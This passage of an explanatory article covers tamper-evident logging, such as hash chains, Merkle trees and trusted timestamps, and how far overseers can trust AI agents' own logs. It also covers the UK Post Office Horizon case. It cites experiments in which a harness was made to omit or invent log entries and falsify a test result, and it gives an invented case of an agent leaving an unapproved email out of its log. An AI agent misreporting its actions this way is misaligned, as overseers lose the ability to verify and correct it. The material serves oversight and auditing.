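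But the method of calculation isn't secret, so anyone who can write to the whole file can recalculate all three hashes, and the rewritten log will pass the check.

An outside copy of the latest hash solves this problem. If the company's auditor received the number 84 on Tuesday evening, the auditor can tell that the log was rewritten because it now ends in 20. In the toy version, the agent could still get back to 84 by changing the last entry to 89 records. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has a practical way to find a replacement entry that produces a chosen hash.

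*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides which actions an AI agent may take and keeps its log this way. The system's checking tool recalculates the chain and reports the first break and whether a row is missing, altered or attached to the wrong predecessor. A second tool gives operators the latest hash so they can store it elsewhere. According to the paper, without such an outside copy, someone with full access could rewrite the entire table undetected.

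Companies may have to erase personal data, and they can also do this without breaking the chain. Each row's hash covers a short fingerprint of the sensitive content instead of the content itself, so the company can delete the content and still verify the chain.

How often the server sends the hash to the auditor also matters. If it does so on the hour, someone who breaks in at 14:50 can rewrite everything logged since 14:00 without being caught. A mismatch shows that the log has changed but doesn't restore the original lines.

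### Protecting old entries from a later break-in

In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published a method for protecting log entries made before an attacker takes over the server, as *NovaFabric* (2026) notes. The server and a trusted second machine start with the same secret key. For each entry, the server uses the current key to calculate a code that nobody could produce without that key, then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key.

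An intruder who takes over just before entry 500 finds key 500 and can calculate key 501 from it. He can't work backwards to key 499, because nobody can practically reverse the hash, so if he alters entry 1, he can't give it a valid code. The trusted machine still has the first key and can calculate every later one to check the log.

The intruder can still write whatever he likes from entry 500 onwards. The method also assumes that the server worked as intended until then. An operator who meant to cheat from the beginning could secretly keep the old keys.

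Checking a plain hash chain means recalculating the hash of every entry, which is slow for a log with millions of entries. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 how to avoid this by arranging the hashes in a tree. In a log of eight entries, for example, the server hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until a single hash at the top covers the whole log.

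To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the server supplies the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The checker combines these with the hash of entry 3 and sees whether the result matches the top hash. The proof needs three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a log of a million. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

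Certificate Transparency uses such trees across the internet. Certificate authorities submit the certificates they issue for websites to public logs. A bank can search these logs for certificates in its name that it never requested. The logs make it hard for an authority to issue a false certificate secretly, though they don't stop it from issuing one. A dishonest log operator might show one version to the bank and another to everyone else, so observers need to compare the top hashes they receive.

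A trusted timestamp is a simpler way to involve an outsider. The company sends the hash of its log to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. The service never sees the log. If someone rewrites Tuesday's log on Friday, the new version can get only a Friday timestamp. But a timestamp doesn't show that no other version of the log exists. A dishonest company could prepare two versions on Tuesday, have both stamped, and later produce the one that suits it. Sending every hash to the same auditor would expose the second version.

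Write-once storage preserves the entries as well as their hashes. It accepts new files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them for a fixed period, so an overseer can recover the original line about the 40 records. Some cloud services let a privileged administrator lift this lock, and there someone other than the log's owner should control the lock. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point about append-only logs in general. If one organisation operates both the agents and the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

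### A false entry with a valid hash

All of these methods protect an entry only after someone has written it. If the agent sends 40 records but logs "4", the chain will protect the 4. If it logs nothing, a checker will find no gap. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and explicitly excludes this problem from its scope. The recorder protects the events that reach it but can't guarantee that every event does.

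Dai and colleagues showed with a real coding agent that a hash chain can verify even when the record it covers is false. The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the only record of what happened. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by one harness, aider, and then made aider write false records in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and invented a sentence in the other 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

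They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

Harnesses sometimes omit events from their logs even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Every line in such a record may be true, but a reader would get a wrong impression of what the agent tried to do.

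### Comparing the log with one the agent didn't write

Dai and colleagues found these omissions because they kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded every message between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. A harness can't do its work without these actions. The second log had its own hash chain and public timestamps, and the harness couldn't write to it.

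A program then compared the two logs. Entries found only in the outside log had been omitted from the harness's record, and entries found only in the harness's record had been invented or altered. The comparison exposed all 28 false records that had passed the hash check.

In a stricter test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before the runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the search for invented material flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The search for omissions flagged 15 of them, but SWE-agent itself had left real gaps in those records.

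A harness could also deceive the model, and the false information would then enter the log of messages too. The researchers tested this by changing a failed software test result to a pass before the model saw it. The messages in the outside log then matched the harness's false record. But the outside log also contained the exit code that the test program had returned to the operating system to signal failure, and this exposed the false result in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide.

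The tests were limited to tasks of seven minutes or less and depended on the honesty of whoever ran the outside log. The model supplier's own copies of all 708 calls in the stricter test matched that log exactly, which is a partial check on that person's honesty.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses an invented case to explain why a second log is necessary. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed and chained, passes verification, and lists three emails with attachments. But the mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, shows four from the agent's account.

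The agent might have sent only the three approved emails that month, or it might also have sent an unapproved fourth and left it out of its log. The log would be identical in both cases, so nobody who reads only that log can know whether the firm's claim is true, however strong the cryptography.

The gateway's log also doesn't establish whether the agent sent the fourth email or a person did so from the same account. An auditor who can't tell should report the question as undecided instead of accusing the agent. Zhao also points out that proving a claim takes different evidence from disproving it. One properly documented unapproved email is enough to refute the firm's claim, but supporting the claim requires a record that would have shown any unapproved email.

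The approvals need an independent record too. If the only evidence that somebody clicked "approve" is in the agent's own chat window, the firm is relying on the agent's account of what happened. A permission server's record of who approved which attachment for which recipient is much better evidence, although it can't show whether the person read the attachment.

From December 2027, the European Union's AI Act will begin requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that the Act's article on this doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, and recommends guidance that calls for each deployment to have a named second writer for every type of important action.

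### Horizon: courts that trusted a faulty computer

Misplaced trust in computer records can cause serious harm even without AI or tampering. Horizon was the accounting software in British Post Office branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office treated the difference as a shortfall and often blamed the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 sub-postmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, all on the basis of Horizon evidence.

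In December 2019, a High Court judge concluded that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts, as Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* recounts. In May 2024, an Act of Parliament quashed the convictions of sub-postmasters blamed for such shortfalls. A hash chain wouldn't have helped the sub-postmasters, because it would have preserved Horizon's wrong balances, and a trusted timestamp would only have proved when Horizon recorded them.

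The rise in convictions was itself a warning. Mayer Brown counts 90 in the 11 years before 1999, or about 8 a year, and most of those came after Horizon's introduction in 1996. From 1999 the average was more than 50 a year. A jump that coincides with a new computer system may mean that the software is catching more thieves, but it is also a reason to examine the system.

As with forgery detectors, even a small false-alarm rate matters when real cases are rare. If 50 of 10,000 sub-postmasters stole in a given year, and Horizon showed a shortfall for all of them but also a false shortfall at 1% of the honest branches, about two thirds of the people under suspicion would be innocent.

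Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act required anyone who relied on a computer's statement in an English court to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing that section. Its report, quoted in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), said that without contrary evidence, "courts will presume that mechanical instruments were in order at the material time", and it counted computers as mechanical instruments.

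A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The other side then has to prove that it worked. In principle this takes little evidence, but an opinion article in Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that someone without access to the system is unlikely to have it. For example, a sub-postmaster could count the cash in the till, but the figure it had to match came from Horizon.

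### Where reform of the presumption stands

Between January and April 2025, the UK government asked for views on the presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) suggested that a reform should cover evidence software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and exclude material a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. It isn't obvious which category a server log belongs in, since software writes each line, but to record an event.

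In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Lord Arbuthnot in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), she withdrew it after discussions with the minister, who preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Arbuthnot added that the minister had sent him examples of stricter practice abroad, such as in France, where whoever relies on digital evidence must show that it is reliable and unaltered.

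Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt but complained that her approach "leaves in place the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament.

On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee approved draft rule changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly. The draft would do less than the amendment. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* describes it as encouraging compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, so it would leave the presumption in place. The draft belongs in Part 20 of the rules, on hearsay, which *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made that June, didn't change.

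The committee's worry is reasonable, because courts handle huge numbers of driving cases that depend on routine computer output. But the withdrawn amendment would have required proof only when someone raised a reasonable challenge. It was weak because a defendant still needs information about the system to raise one, and Baroness Kidron asked in the debate how people could do this without proper access. Giving the sub-postmasters the system's known error reports would probably have helped them more than changing the presumption alone.

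### Who writes, who can alter and who keeps a copy

An overseer who receives a log should first find out who wrote it. Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent sent out confidential data, and the log shows no such transfer. If the agent writes the log and often leaves such transfers out, the log might show none in 99% of cases where the agent sent nothing and in 60% of cases where it sent data. The likelihood ratio in favor of no transfer is then 0.99 / 0.60, or about 1.7. If a firewall that all traffic must pass through writes the log, and misses only 2% of such transfers, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.02, or about 50. Adding a hash chain to the agent's log wouldn't change the 60%, because a hash chain detects changes to recorded entries but can't detect transfers the agent never recorded.

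Trust in a log also depends on who can alter it afterwards. The agent's account should not have permission to write to the firewall's log, and ideally neither should the people who run the agent. A manager whose bonus depends on the agent's success may have as much reason as a dishonest agent to delete an entry.

Finally, somebody who wouldn't gain from altering the log should hold a copy of it, or at least a recent hash. For the company's own audits, that holder could be a separate security team. If a customer suspects the company itself, somebody outside the company needs to hold the copy.

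In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, the second log was almost three times the size of the records it checked, although it could have been much smaller. A second log may also contain private messages, so the overseer should limit what the log keeps and who can read it. These drawbacks are easier to justify for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders than for every file an agent opens.
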